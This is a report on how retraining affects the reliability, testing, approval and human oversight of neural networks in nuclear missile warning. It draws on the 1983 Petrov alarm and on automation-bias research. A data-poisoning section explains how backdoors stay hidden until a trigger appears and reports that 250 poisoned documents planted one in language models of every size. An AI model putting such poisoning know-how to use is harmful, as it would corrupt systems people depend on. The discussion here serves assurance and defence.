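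Even without new categories, retraining changes many individual answers. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, repeatedly retrained small networks on random resamples of nine chemistry datasets. Overall accuracy typically differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points between two retrainings, but the networks disagreed on 8.0 to 21.8 per cent of the test cases. The training sets ranged from 304 to 4,658 examples. Twenty years of real missile events, at about 65 a year, would provide about 1,300 examples, which is within that range. However, the chemistry networks were only 72 to 87 per cent accurate, and more accurate networks have less room to disagree.

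Averaging several networks cut the disagreement by 40 to 54 per cent when each was trained on its own resample, but did not reliably help when all were trained on the same sample. Prastalo and Jablonka also found that a single extra retraining can show which answers are unstable. Reviewing the least stable 30 per cent of cases would have caught between 58 and 100 per cent of the changes.

### Training twice on the same data

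Retraining can change a network even if the data stay the same, as the 50 radar networks described earlier showed. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

Newer experiments suggest that the effect of retraining depends on the type of network. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested several networks that control a cheap robot arm. For one type, two training runs on the same 100 demonstrations produced one network that succeeded in six of ten attempts and another that succeeded in none. With 200 demonstrations the order reversed, to three and seven successes, but the network with seven succeeded only twice in ten attempts when tested again six days later. Another type showed no detectable difference between runs. Ten attempts are too few to separate the effects of training from ordinary variation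 between tests.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports the results of training a language model repeatedly with only the random seed changed. Scores varied between runs by about twice the margin of error that researchers usually quote, which covers only the choice of test questions. If a retrained missile filter scores slightly better than the old one, engineers can't attribute the improvement to the new data until they know how much scores vary between runs that differ only in their seed. They also need to deploy the exact weights they tested, since another run of the same procedure would produce a different network.

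### How quickly the evidence runs out

Suppose a network that assesses whether tracks are part of an attack processes 78,000 tracks a year, the volume the Space Force reports, and makes no errors. Suppose also that each retraining voids all earlier evidence. The rule of three then gives these upper limits on its error rate just before each retraining.

| Time between retrainings | Error-free tracks | 95 per cent upper bound on errors |
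|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 780,000 | 0.3 a year |
| One year | 78,000 | 3 a year |
| Three months | 19,500 | 12 a year |
| One month | 6,500 | 36 a year |

Frequent retraining shortens each version's operating record, so engineers can prove less about the network even if retraining doesn't make it worse. A new version has no operating record on its first day. To support a claim of fewer than one false assessment a century, engineers would need 300 error-free years without retraining.

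Retraining voids old test results, but engineers can still replay the old recordings through the new version. A computer processing ten tracks a second could get through 20 years of recordings in under two days. If the new version made no errors, the replay would support the limit given earlier for a 20-year archive, about one error every seven years, regardless of how the old version performed.

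Replaying archived recordings through a retrained network is a fair test only if engineers kept those recordings out of training. If they replay the archive through several candidate versions and choose the one with the fewest errors, its result will also look better than it should. And the archive can't show how the network handles the new missile or sensor that made retraining necessary.

### When earlier evidence carries over

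Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, past operating experience counts as evidence only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too strict. They argue that small changes can make a system much less reliable but rarely do, so the old record still provides some evidence.

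Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, calculated how much it could be worth. Let φ be the assessors' confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, however good the old one was. Suppose the old version has an unlimited record without errors, and the new version has handled n cases without an error. The assessors' confidence that the new version meets a required error rate p is then at least

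φ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n]

where ε is a lower error rate that the designers were aiming for. When the new version enters service, n is zero and the formula reduces to φ. Even a perfect record can't guarantee more confidence in the new version than the assessors have in the change itself. If they are 90 per cent sure that retraining did no harm, reaching 95 per cent would take another 83 years without an error, as in the earlier example with the same targets.

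The record from before a retraining is only as useful as the evidence that the retraining did no harm. Assessors could look for that evidence in how earlier retrainings turned out, but to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 20 does harm, they would need about 60 in a row that did none. At four a year, that would take 15 years. They would also have to recognise harm. If one retraining raised the rate of false assessments from one every 1,000 years to one every ten years, they would probably see no sign of it in the three months before the next retraining.

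The wording of the claim matters too. Engineers might know only that networks from their current process are usually no worse than those from an older one. Under that weaker assumption, a longer clean record for the old version can eventually reduce confidence in the new one, because the record may mean that the old version was exceptionally good, and its replacement may not match it.

Salako and colleagues describe a case where there is unusually strong reason to believe that a new system is no worse than the old one. If engineers leave a system unchanged and add an independent safety monitor, the new system should fail only where the old one would also have failed. In missile warning, this holds for only one kind of error at a time. A monitor that can only cancel alarms can't add false positives but can add misses, and the reverse is true of one that can only add alarms. Retraining the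 whole network can add either kind of error, because any score can move up or down.

The most recent calculation, in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), is for an unchanged self-driving car that has operated safely in winter and now has to operate in summer. Given 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace about 120 summer ones. The paper lists retraining among the changes that raise the same problem, but leaves software updates to later work, so the ratio doesn't apply to a retrained network.

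Bad results should sometimes carry over as well. Suppose a network makes an error on its 1,000th track, engineers retrain it, and the new version handles 19,000 tracks without an error. If they count only the new version's record, the upper bound on the error rate is about one in 6,300. If they assume that retraining changed nothing and count all 20,000 tracks, the bound is about one in 4,200. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright in favour of the second, more cautious calculation. Counting only the new version's record would be more cautious if the error had followed a long clean record.

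Another approach is to compare each version with the one before. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends such comparisons because any retraining may invalidate fixed evidence. Relative performance is easier to test than an absolute error rate, but small losses can add up. If every quarterly update made errors 5 per cent more common, an increase too small for a test to detect, errors would be about 2.7 times as common after five years. Also comparing each version with a fixed early one would make that decline easier to see.

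### Data poisoning

Each retraining also gives an enemy another chance to interfere. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the network learns to make a mistake. Hruby and Miller warn that such poisoning is often hard to detect until the mistake happens. A backdoor is especially hard to find because the network behaves normally unless its input contains a particular trigger, which ordinary tests are unlikely to include.

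Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred such documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data.

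Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In a separate test, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor only slowly, so such retraining can't be relied on to remove one quickly.

A classified collection of missile tracks is far harder to tamper with than the public web pages language models learn from, and corrupting a small track classifier might take more or fewer than 250 poisoned examples. But a missile-warning network has few real missiles to learn from. At 65 real events a year, a quarterly update would add about 16, so even two or three false labels would be a large share of the new data. An attacker might also target the simulator that produces synthetic missiles, or a contractor who labels the data. A rival country can influence the recordings without breaking into anything,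 because it decides what it launches and when.

### Four ways to update a network

When retraining, engineers can choose how much of the network to change, which affects both which errors are likely and how much of the earlier test evidence still applies.

| Method | What changes | Main weakness | Old results that still apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | All the weights, from a new random start | Negative flips and variation between runs | None directly |
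| Fine-tuning | Some or all of the existing weights | Forgetting | None directly |
| Continual learning | The network, repeatedly | Each version has little time to build up a record | Few |
| Separate module | Nothing in the old network | Errors by the new module, and growing complexity | Those for the old network, if its inputs stay the same |

Full retraining on old and new data together gives the best protection against forgetting, but Ricci and colleagues note that training from scratch produces the most negative flips. Fine-tuning is quicker, but it still causes some flips even when engineers limit it to the last layer. When Ricci and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer of a network that already recognised photographs and added new categories, the negative flip rate was 7.1 per cent.

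Continual learning covers methods for updating a network repeatedly without losing old abilities. The most dependable is replay, which mixes stored old examples into the new data. *Cross-User Adaptation for sEMG Gesture Recognition via Continual Learning* (2026) tested it on networks that recognise hand gestures from muscle signals. With replay, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 1.8 to 5.8 per cent. With a method that discourages changes to important weights, it fell by 16.2 to 28.5 per cent, about as much as with no protection. For the drone detector, replaying 300 examples of various sizes cut forgetting by half or more, though each result came from a single training run.

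Engineers can also freeze most of the network. Karantaidis, Pantsios and colleagues (2024), in *IncSAR*, trained two networks to extract features from radar pictures and then fixed their weights. For each new vehicle type, the software stored a typical pattern of features, and it labelled new pictures by comparing them with the stored patterns. On the MSTAR vehicles, average accuracy was 99.6 per cent and fell by 0.33 per cent as types were added. Networks can score well on MSTAR by recognising the background, so the method might do worse elsewhere. Adding a type can also make the software mislabel pictures it used to label correctly, because they match the new pattern more closely.

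Some continual-learning systems update themselves in service. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes one that US Navy researchers built with monitors and a test set to catch forgetting. They tried it on small images of digits that rotated over time. Retraining kept accuracy higher when the images changed slowly but made no significant difference when they changed quickly. The incoming images came without correct labels, so the system had to estimate its accuracy from its own measures of confidence. Missile-warning data would probably change fastest in a war, when there would be little time to check the labels.

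Engineers preserve the most test evidence by leaving the old network unchanged and training a separate one to recognise the new missile. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that a change to one component may need only local checks if the component still exchanges data with the rest of the system in the agreed way. If the new network can only add alarms, the combined system will detect everything the old network detected. But the new network could raise a false alarm on any track it examines, so it would need as much testing as the old one.

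A hand-written rule could reduce that burden by sending the module only tracks from the new missile's known launch areas. If one track in 1,000 came from those areas, the old test results would still apply to the other 99.9 per cent. To show that the module causes fewer than one false assessment a century, engineers would need about 23,400 error-free trials instead of 23 million. Most would have to be simulated, because real operation would still take 300 years to produce that many. The old network would also still assess any missile of the new type launched from elsewhere.

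After 20 new missiles, there might be 20 modules, each with its own false alarms, and engineers would have to test how they work together. Modules are also little help with a new satellite, because the satellite changes the data that the old network receives.

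## How could an updated network be approved and returned to service?

No public document appears to describe how any country would approve a retrained neural network for missile warning. The nearest evidence comes from the US Air Force's rules for nuclear weapon software and from records of a 2016 upgrade to the SBIRS ground software.

| Step | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Record versions of data, code and weights | Documented for nuclear weapon software, inferred for warning networks |
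| Regression tests | Documented for nuclear weapon software; the 2016 tests also replayed recorded events |
| Security approval | Security testing documented for the 2016 upgrade, with results classified |
| Nuclear certification | Documented for weapon systems, but probably doesn't cover warning |
| Shadow running | Parallel running documented for the 2016 upgrade, inferred for networks |
| Crew training and release | Documented for the 2016 upgrade |
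| Rollback | Required by the Pentagon's AI testing manual in general terms, details inferred |

### From new data to a tested version

Suppose a country tests a new missile and engineers retrain the Space Force's track filter to recognise it. They first need to record exactly what they plan to release: the weights, training data, labels, training code, random seed, threshold and versions of the software that feeds the filter. A threshold chosen for the old weights may be wrong for the new ones, so engineers should approve and release all these items together.

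The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) counts data and configuration files as software if they affect what a weapon system does. By that definition, a network's weights would be software. The manual tells independent testers to rebuild a program from its source code and compare the result bit by bit with the delivered copy. Testers can easily check that two copies of a weights file match, but repeating the training may not reproduce the file, because processors working in parallel can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this slows training. The slowdown would matter little for a small filter.

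Regression testing means rerunning old tests to check that a change has not broken anything. For ordinary software, the manual lets the extent of retesting depend on which sections of code changed. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so engineers can't assume that any part is unaffected and should rerun every test.

They also need to compare the two versions case by case. Suppose the archive holds 1,300 real missiles, about 20 years' worth, of which 20 were submarine-launched. The old filter missed four missiles, none of them submarine-launched. The new one misses only three, but two of those are submarine-launched, so the miss rate for that type has risen from zero to 10 per cent. A sensible rule would stop the release whenever the new version misses a missile that the old one caught, until analysts have found the cause.

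Evidence about the new missile will be weaker, because engineers may have few recordings of it. If the filter detects it in three launches out of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate is 63 per cent. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)³ = 0.05, because the rule of three doesn't work with so few trials. Most of the evidence would have to come from simulation.

Security officials would then examine the new version. In 2016 testers found cybersecurity problems in the SBIRS upgrade, and the Pentagon's operational test office reported them to Air Force leaders in classified memos, according to DOT&E's *SBIRS High*. The office recommended running penetration tests, in which friendly attackers try to break in, early enough to fix any problems before the final tests. For a neural network, reviewers would also need to check the training data and labels for poisoning.

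### Nuclear certification

The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), updated in March 2026, sets out how new or modified items, including software, become eligible for nuclear operations. A programme manager describes the change in an impact statement. If officials decide that the change affects certification, the manager must complete an agreed plan of tests and analysis. If the plan requires it, the command that will use the item also trains and inspects the first unit. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center then signs a summary and updates its master list of certified items. Units receive the new version under a technical order. Any later change that affects certification restarts the process.

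These rules probably don't cover a missile-warning filter, because the software manual applies mainly to programs that handle data used to target, arm, authorise, launch or monitor a nuclear weapon, and that list doesn't include early warning. However, NORAD's warning system combines data from "certified sources", according to a government notice reposted as InstantMarkets' *Request for Information RFI for FA872323R0003*, so warning sensors seem to need some kind of approval. It is unclear what that involves.

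The manual still shows how strict nuclear rules can be. An organisation outside the developer's company and chain of command must check the most critical software and keep its test methods from the developer. The copy in service must be identical to the certified one, which would rule out a network that kept learning after certification. Source code should also be easy to understand and audit, even if another program generated it. Nobody can audit a network's weights in that way, so a network would probably need a formal exemption.

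A provision on navigation addresses a problem much like fusing satellite and radar data. Under it, two independent navigation sources that rely on different physics may not need independent verification, but the software that combines them would most likely need the strictest level. By the same reasoning, a network that fuses satellite and radar data should face tighter control than one that processes data from a single sensor.

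The manual also bars developers of nuclear-critical software from using continuous delivery, in which they release small updates frequently. Such software should not even take input from a program that is continuously updated. But Space Operations Command presents the "continuous integration and delivery of new capabilities" as an advantage of FORGE. The two policies are compatible because FORGE supplies warnings and doesn't control weapons. However, the stricter rules protect only against unauthorised or accidental use of a weapon, so they don't prevent a president from properly authorising a launch because of a false alarm.

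### Crew training and the risk of testing

Crews need to learn how the new version behaves, including the errors it tends to make. The 2016 tests included trained operational crews, according to Space Systems Command. A contract notice republished by SAM Daily (2021) includes a request for simulations that feed warning systems and their displays during exercises. Crews could use these simulations to practise with a new filter.

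Testing an update can cause a false alarm. The U.S. Space Force says the simulation behind the November 1979 alarm was part of a test of new attack-warning software, and that NORAD had planned to run the test on an off-line backup system. GAO reported in 1981 that NORAD had since set up a separate test centre with equivalent computers for $16 million. Engineers could then test software, even under heavy loads, without using the live system.

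### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new version receives the same live data as the old one, but crews act only on the old version's output. Engineers record the new version's output and compare it with the old version's.

The 2016 upgrade is the closest public precedent. Live messages first reached the new control centre that January, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SBIRS, DSP Satellites Transferred to New Ground System*. From 12 June to 30 August the new system ran in parallel with the old one. Because this was a period of trial use, crews may have acted on some of the new system's output. DOT&E reports that evaluators judged the system on real events, simulated satellite data and recordings of earlier events. The Air Force accepted it on 2 December, according to Los Angeles Air Force Base's *New SBIRS Block 10 Ground System achieves operational acceptance* (2016).

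Shadow running uses real data, so it is good at revealing crashes, delays and common false alarms. It also needs little labelling, because analysts can focus on the tracks where the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 1 per cent of the Space Force's 6,500 monthly tracks, one analyst could review all 65 in about 11 hours. The new version must receive tracks before the old one filters them, or it will never process any missiles that the old one rejects.

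An 80-day trial like the one in 2016 would prove much less about rare errors. The table gives the limits that such a trial could support if the new version made no errors.

| Possible error | Chances to observe it in 80 days | 95 per cent upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a real missile, at 65 events a year | 14 missiles | 19 per cent of missiles |
| Missing a real missile, at six events a day | 480 missiles | 0.6 per cent of missiles |
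| Falsely reporting an attack | 17,000 tracks | 14 false reports a year |
| Missing a real attack | None | No limit |

If no attack occurs, the trial gives no information about how the network would handle one. In the formula used earlier, the chance of passing is (1 − p)^0, which equals 1 whatever the miss rate p. A network that could not recognise any attack would be as likely to pass as a perfect one, however long the trial lasted. Engineers can feed simulated attacks to the shadow copy, but the result then depends on the simulator. Shadow running also can't show how crews would respond to the new version, since they don't act on its output.

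### Rollback

Rollback means returning to the previous version if the new one goes wrong. Engineers have to keep the old weights together with the threshold and input software they were designed for, and check regularly that the whole package still runs. They should also decide in advance what would trigger a rollback and who could order it.

Around 1980, NORAD's communications system had two computers, one processing live data while the other ran as a backup, according to GAO. A backup computer protects against hardware failure, but not against errors in a new network that both computers run. Leaving the old version on the backup for the first few months would let operators switch back to it quickly.

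Returning to the old filter can also cause problems, because it still won't recognise the new missile and may not work with data from a new satellite. Switching during an alarm would change the evidence while officers were judging it. It would be safer to show them both versions' assessments and switch afterwards.

### Three models of change control

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices seek approval for some software changes before they make them. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's final guidance on plans for such changes in devices that use AI. A plan must describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for making them and assess their impact, according to Jha's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*. The manufacturer can then make the listed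 changes without a new application for each one, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). Changes outside the plan still need FDA review.

A plan for a missile filter might let engineers add new missile types if the inputs and network design stayed the same. The new version might have to detect all 300 missiles in a sealed test set, catch every archived missile that the old version caught, and complete 80 days of shadow running. A new satellite, or a decision to hide rejected tracks instead of marking them, would trigger a new review. Agreeing on the standards in advance would avoid setting them in a hurry, but regulators would have to approve the tests before seeing the new version. In medicine, later diagnoses may show that a test was inadequate. Attack assessments provide no such feedback, so these plans would suit track filters better than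 networks that raise attack alarms.

Aviation regulators have concentrated on frozen networks. The manufacturer fixes the weights and conditions of use before approval, and a retrained network counts as a design change. American rules class a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and as major otherwise. Retraining is hard to classify this way, because a tiny change in the weights can remove a whole ability, as it did in the drone detector described earlier. Freezing would suit a network that can raise an attack alarm, because evidence would build up on a single version. However, a frozen network would probably become outdated faster in missile warning than in an airliner, because rival countries develop missiles and decoys to evade detection.

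The US Navy clears an aircraft to fly in a stated configuration and within stated limits, and a change to either generally needs a new clearance. Lyon (2023), in *An Introduction to Framework Adaptations for Additional Assurance*, argues that traditional testing of a neural network for this purpose would cost too much, take too long, leave an incomplete understanding of what the network can do, and make no allowance for frequent updates. Lyon's student thesis, which is not Navy policy, proposes a testing framework adapted to neural networks. A warning programme could similarly clear a network only for certain satellites, regions and missile types, then widen the list as evidence accumulates. Each update would still involve the cost and time problems Lyon describes.

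### Outdated or undertested

Testing an updated network for longer makes a serious fault less likely to go unnoticed, but crews have to use the outdated network in the meantime. How soon to release the update depends on how many errors the old version makes and how likely the new one is to have a serious fault. Suppose a new type of missile accounts for 10 per cent of launches and the old network misses 30 per cent of that type, or 3 per cent of all missiles. The updated network should miss almost none, but retraining may have damaged it so badly that it misses 20 per cent of all missiles. Releasing it immediately would reduce the expected number of misses if the chance of such damage were below 15 per cent, because 15 per cent of 20 per cent is 3 per cent.

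Engineers may not know whether that chance is 5 per cent or 25 per cent. Shadow running would help, since a filter that missed 20 per cent of missiles would have only about a 4 per cent chance of detecting all 14 in an 80-day trial. Crews would have to rely on the old filter during the trial. The average also does not show the worst outcome, a war starting while crews are using a badly damaged filter.

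Engineers could avoid much of this dilemma for a filter by running both versions and showing crews any track that either one passes. The system would then miss a missile only if both versions rejected its track. If each version passes 1,300 tracks a month, crews would examine between 1,300 and 2,600, depending on the overlap. This works less well for networks that raise attack alarms, because crews would receive the false alarms of both versions.

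The 2016 upgrade took about 11 months from the first live messages to acceptance. It combined ground systems from three locations, so approving a retrained filter should be quicker. But if every FORGE update took that long, each would be almost a year out of date when it entered service. The Department of the Air Force tells programmes that use continuous delivery to put more resources into regression testing instead of cutting tests to meet a release date.

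### Secret data and software in orbit

Secrecy makes it harder to test an update independently. DIU expects companies to demonstrate their threat-synthesis software in an unclassified test environment. Engineers would probably have to retrain the chosen software on classified data later, so the demonstration results would not apply directly to the retrained version. Outsiders also can't learn much from past changes. The Pentagon's inspector general evaluated whether the Air Force had followed its recommendations on modifying a mobile missile-warning ground system, but the report is classified (DoD OIG, 2019).

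A network aboard a satellite would be harder to update than one on the ground. The satellite might not have enough computing power to run two versions at once. Engineers can't easily repair a satellite if an update fails, so they would want to keep a working older version in protected memory. If the network discarded data before transmission, engineers could not replay those data through the next version. Rounding differences could also make the network behave slightly differently on the satellite's processor than on the ground. For nuclear software, the Air Force manual already treats a move to a different processor as a reason for new checks. There is little public information on whether warning satellites carry neural networks, so these difficulties are inferences from how satellites work.

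### Connected systems and commercial models

Improving one program can disrupt others that depend on it. Suppose a display alerts the duty officer when the filter's score exceeds 0.8, and the old filter gave missiles an average score of 0.89. The new filter is better at separating missiles from clouds but gives missiles an average score of 0.78. The filter's test results would improve, but the officer would no longer be alerted to many missiles. Engineers need to test the whole system, and they may have to adjust the new scores to match the old scale.

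Bowsher told Congress in 1985 that NORAD's software was hard to change because its functions were not separate. Modular software, such as the independently upgradable components that DIU wants, makes one part easier to replace, but other parts can still depend on the scores that part produces. When developers change the most critical nuclear software, the Air Force manual requires independent testers to analyse every component that connects to it.

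A vendor that runs a commercial model on its own computers can replace the weights without the military's involvement while keeping the product's name. The military's test results would then apply to a model no longer in use. A contract could require the vendor to supply a fixed copy that the military runs itself, and let the military refuse updates. Even then, the model's origins may be uncertain. Adelard warns that pre-trained models from outside suppliers often lack clear records of their code and training data, and may contain accidental or malicious backdoors. It thinks the benefits could still justify using such models where the hazards are lower.

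### Updating in a crisis

Pressure to skip approval steps would be greatest in a crisis, when an enemy might jam sensors or use new decoys. In one day of shadow running, a new version would process about 214 tracks. Even if it made no errors that day, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate of false attack reports would be three a day.

Commanders would have safer options than installing a new network. They could adjust the threshold within limits that engineers had already tested, show crews every track, or return to the previous version. Engineers could also prepare and test versions in peacetime for the kinds of jamming they expect. If an enemy used an unforeseen decoy, commanders might still have good reason to try an untested update. They could limit the risk by running it alongside the old version only for advice, without letting it hide tracks or raise alarms on its own.

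## Can human operators catch the machine's errors?

Governments usually answer doubts about AI in nuclear command by promising that a person will always decide. This protects against a false alarm only if that person can tell when the software is wrong. The best-known case of a person catching such an error happened in the Soviet Union in 1983.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow. His job was to check alerts from Oko, a new system of nine satellites that monitored American missile fields in turn. They viewed the fields at a grazing angle, through a thick layer of air that was supposed to absorb stray sunlight.

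That night the sun, the Malmstrom missile base in Montana and the satellite Cosmos 1382, almost 32,000 kilometres up, were in line. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think there were probably scattered clouds high above the base, with little air above them to absorb light. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but at this angle, which occurs near the autumn equinox, they acted as mirrors. The infrared sensors picked up a glare like a rocket plume's.

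The software reported one launch, then a second about a minute later, then three more as other clouds reflected sunlight. Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest" and that the warning changed from "launch" to "missile strike". A program meant to filter out cloud reflections had failed, according to RFE/RL. The alerts also went automatically to the General Staff, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), so Petrov could not hold them back and could only tell his superiors whether he believed them.

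Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* says he decided less than five minutes after the first alert. He was never sure he was right, and 30 years later he put the odds at 50-50.

Petrov gave several reasons for his doubt, and the best was the number of missiles. His training had taught him that an American attack would involve hundreds, and the screen showed five. Suppose that an alarm in a crisis is 91 per cent likely to be real, as in the earlier example. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms caused by clouds always show only a few, the probability that his alarm was real falls to about 9 per cent. But if one attack in five might begin with a few missiles, perhaps to blind the radars, it falls only to about 67 per cent.

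Petrov also noted that ground radar had detected nothing, but this was weak evidence so early. Forden and colleagues write that the radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning and the satellites about 30. A real missile would therefore have appeared on radar only roughly 15 minutes after launch, well after Petrov had decided.

His knowledge of the system was more useful. Russia Matters describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's programs and knew that it had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. The strength of the alert also made him suspicious. He told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all in those circumstances. His crew also checked the equipment, and every report was "correct", according to an obituary in the AI Incident Database. The sensors had detected real light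 and the computers were running normally, so a search for broken parts could not have found the error.

Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war single-handedly. The BBC article says that Soviet protocol called for retaliation, but Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disputes this in Korducki (2025), *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. He says that several higher command centres would have assessed the alarm, and that Soviet leaders would have fired only after nuclear explosions on their own territory. He still thinks Petrov showed courage in contradicting a computer system that the Soviet military was very proud of.

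The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic as a backup. It viewed the missile fields from a very different angle, so at least one satellite would always be free of reflections. Engineers also changed the software.

### What Petrov would know if a network came first

If a neural network had combined the satellite and radar data and removed unlikely tracks before anything reached Petrov's screen, the display would largely have determined whether he could still use each of his reasons for doubt.

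| Reason for doubt in 1983 | Would an operator still have it? |
|---|---|
| Only five missiles | Yes, if the screen shows each track, but not if it shows only a probability of attack |
| Nothing on radar | Only if the radar assessment stays separate |
| Knowledge of the system's flaws | Much less, because nobody can read the weights as rules and retraining changes them |
| A suspiciously strong alert | Probably not, because networks often report high confidence |

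Designers could preserve the first two by showing the number of tracks and a separate result for each sensor. The third is harder to preserve because Petrov had worked on the program he was judging, while a future operator might be using a network whose weights engineers had replaced a month before. Crews could learn a network's typical mistakes through practice, but would have to learn them again after each retraining.

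A network might also have prevented the alarm. Engineers can calculate when the sun, a missile base and a satellite will line up, and a network given those angles could learn to give less weight to bright spots at such times. But it would have needed examples to train on, and Oko had been in service for less than a year, so there may have been no recordings of an autumn equinox. A simple hand-written rule could have handled the same alignment, but only if someone had anticipated it.

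### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using students in a simple flight simulator. Some had only gauges, while others also had a computer that was usually right. When the computer did not flag a problem visible on the gauges, students with the computer responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students with only gauges. When the computer gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

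Both errors could occur in early warning. An officer might overlook a missile that a filter had marked as unlikely, or accept a false attack report even though the radar showed nothing. The students' percentages don't apply to warning crews, who have far more training and know how serious a mistake would be.

The largest experiment in a military setting covered 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked them to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI aid. They described some aids as highly competent and others as less so, and measured how much participants already knew about AI.

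People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, while those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. How much people relied on the aid also depended on how hard the task was and how the aid was described. If the same is true of warning crews, telling them that a filter missed nothing in testing could make them less likely to question it.

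Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable substitute for the fairly junior personnel who would identify aircraft. The public is a weaker substitute for officers who assess nuclear warnings, since those officers work in teams and follow set procedures. A survey also can't reproduce the fear of being wrong, which could reduce automation bias, since the research Horowitz and Kahn review shows that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise.

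Researchers have since run a survey experiment with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the American military.

*AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment that put people in a simulated crisis similar to Petrov's, with an AI system to support their decisions. It reports evidence of automation bias. The experiment's design is useful for tests with real crews, but results from ordinary participants can't show how often those crews would make the same mistake.

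Accidents show that automation bias can affect trained crews too. In 2003, during the Iraq war, American-made Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to errors in the automated tracking and identification systems and partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings. The crews had the authority to intervene, but only moments in which to use it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare American air-defence accidents with others involving Tesla cars and Boeing and Airbus aircraft. They conclude that automation bias can cause knowledgeable users to make even obvious errors, but that training, design and procedures can reduce it.

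Fear of blame can also discourage officers from overruling a machine. An officer who overrules it takes personal responsibility, whereas one who agrees with it can blame the software if it turns out to be wrong. Petrov told the BBC that nobody would have criticised him if he had passed the alarm on as real. He reported it as false, received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook, and believed that investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat.

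Reliance on software may also weaken the skills needed to overrule it. Defense One (2026) quoted a warning that AI tools can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot "rare exceptions". It also reported research from the Wharton business school in which people followed a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. Those results concern chatbots, which give fluent explanations. A classifier that shows only a score may be less persuasive, but it also gives an officer less to examine.

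Horowitz (2026) expects that automation bias may become less likely as people gain experience with AI. In nuclear warning, however, crews would gain experience mainly with routine launches, so they would learn little about how the network behaves in an attack.

### Rare targets and trust in alarms

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without a computer's advice. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), in which volunteers looked for tools in images resembling luggage X-rays.

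| Share of pictures containing a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 30 per cent |

People may miss rare targets because they learn to stop looking sooner when they seldom find anything. Some misses may just be hasty responses. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that misses fell sharply when volunteers could correct an answer they had just given. Warning crews need a similar chance to reverse a decision, and they would have only minutes to do so.

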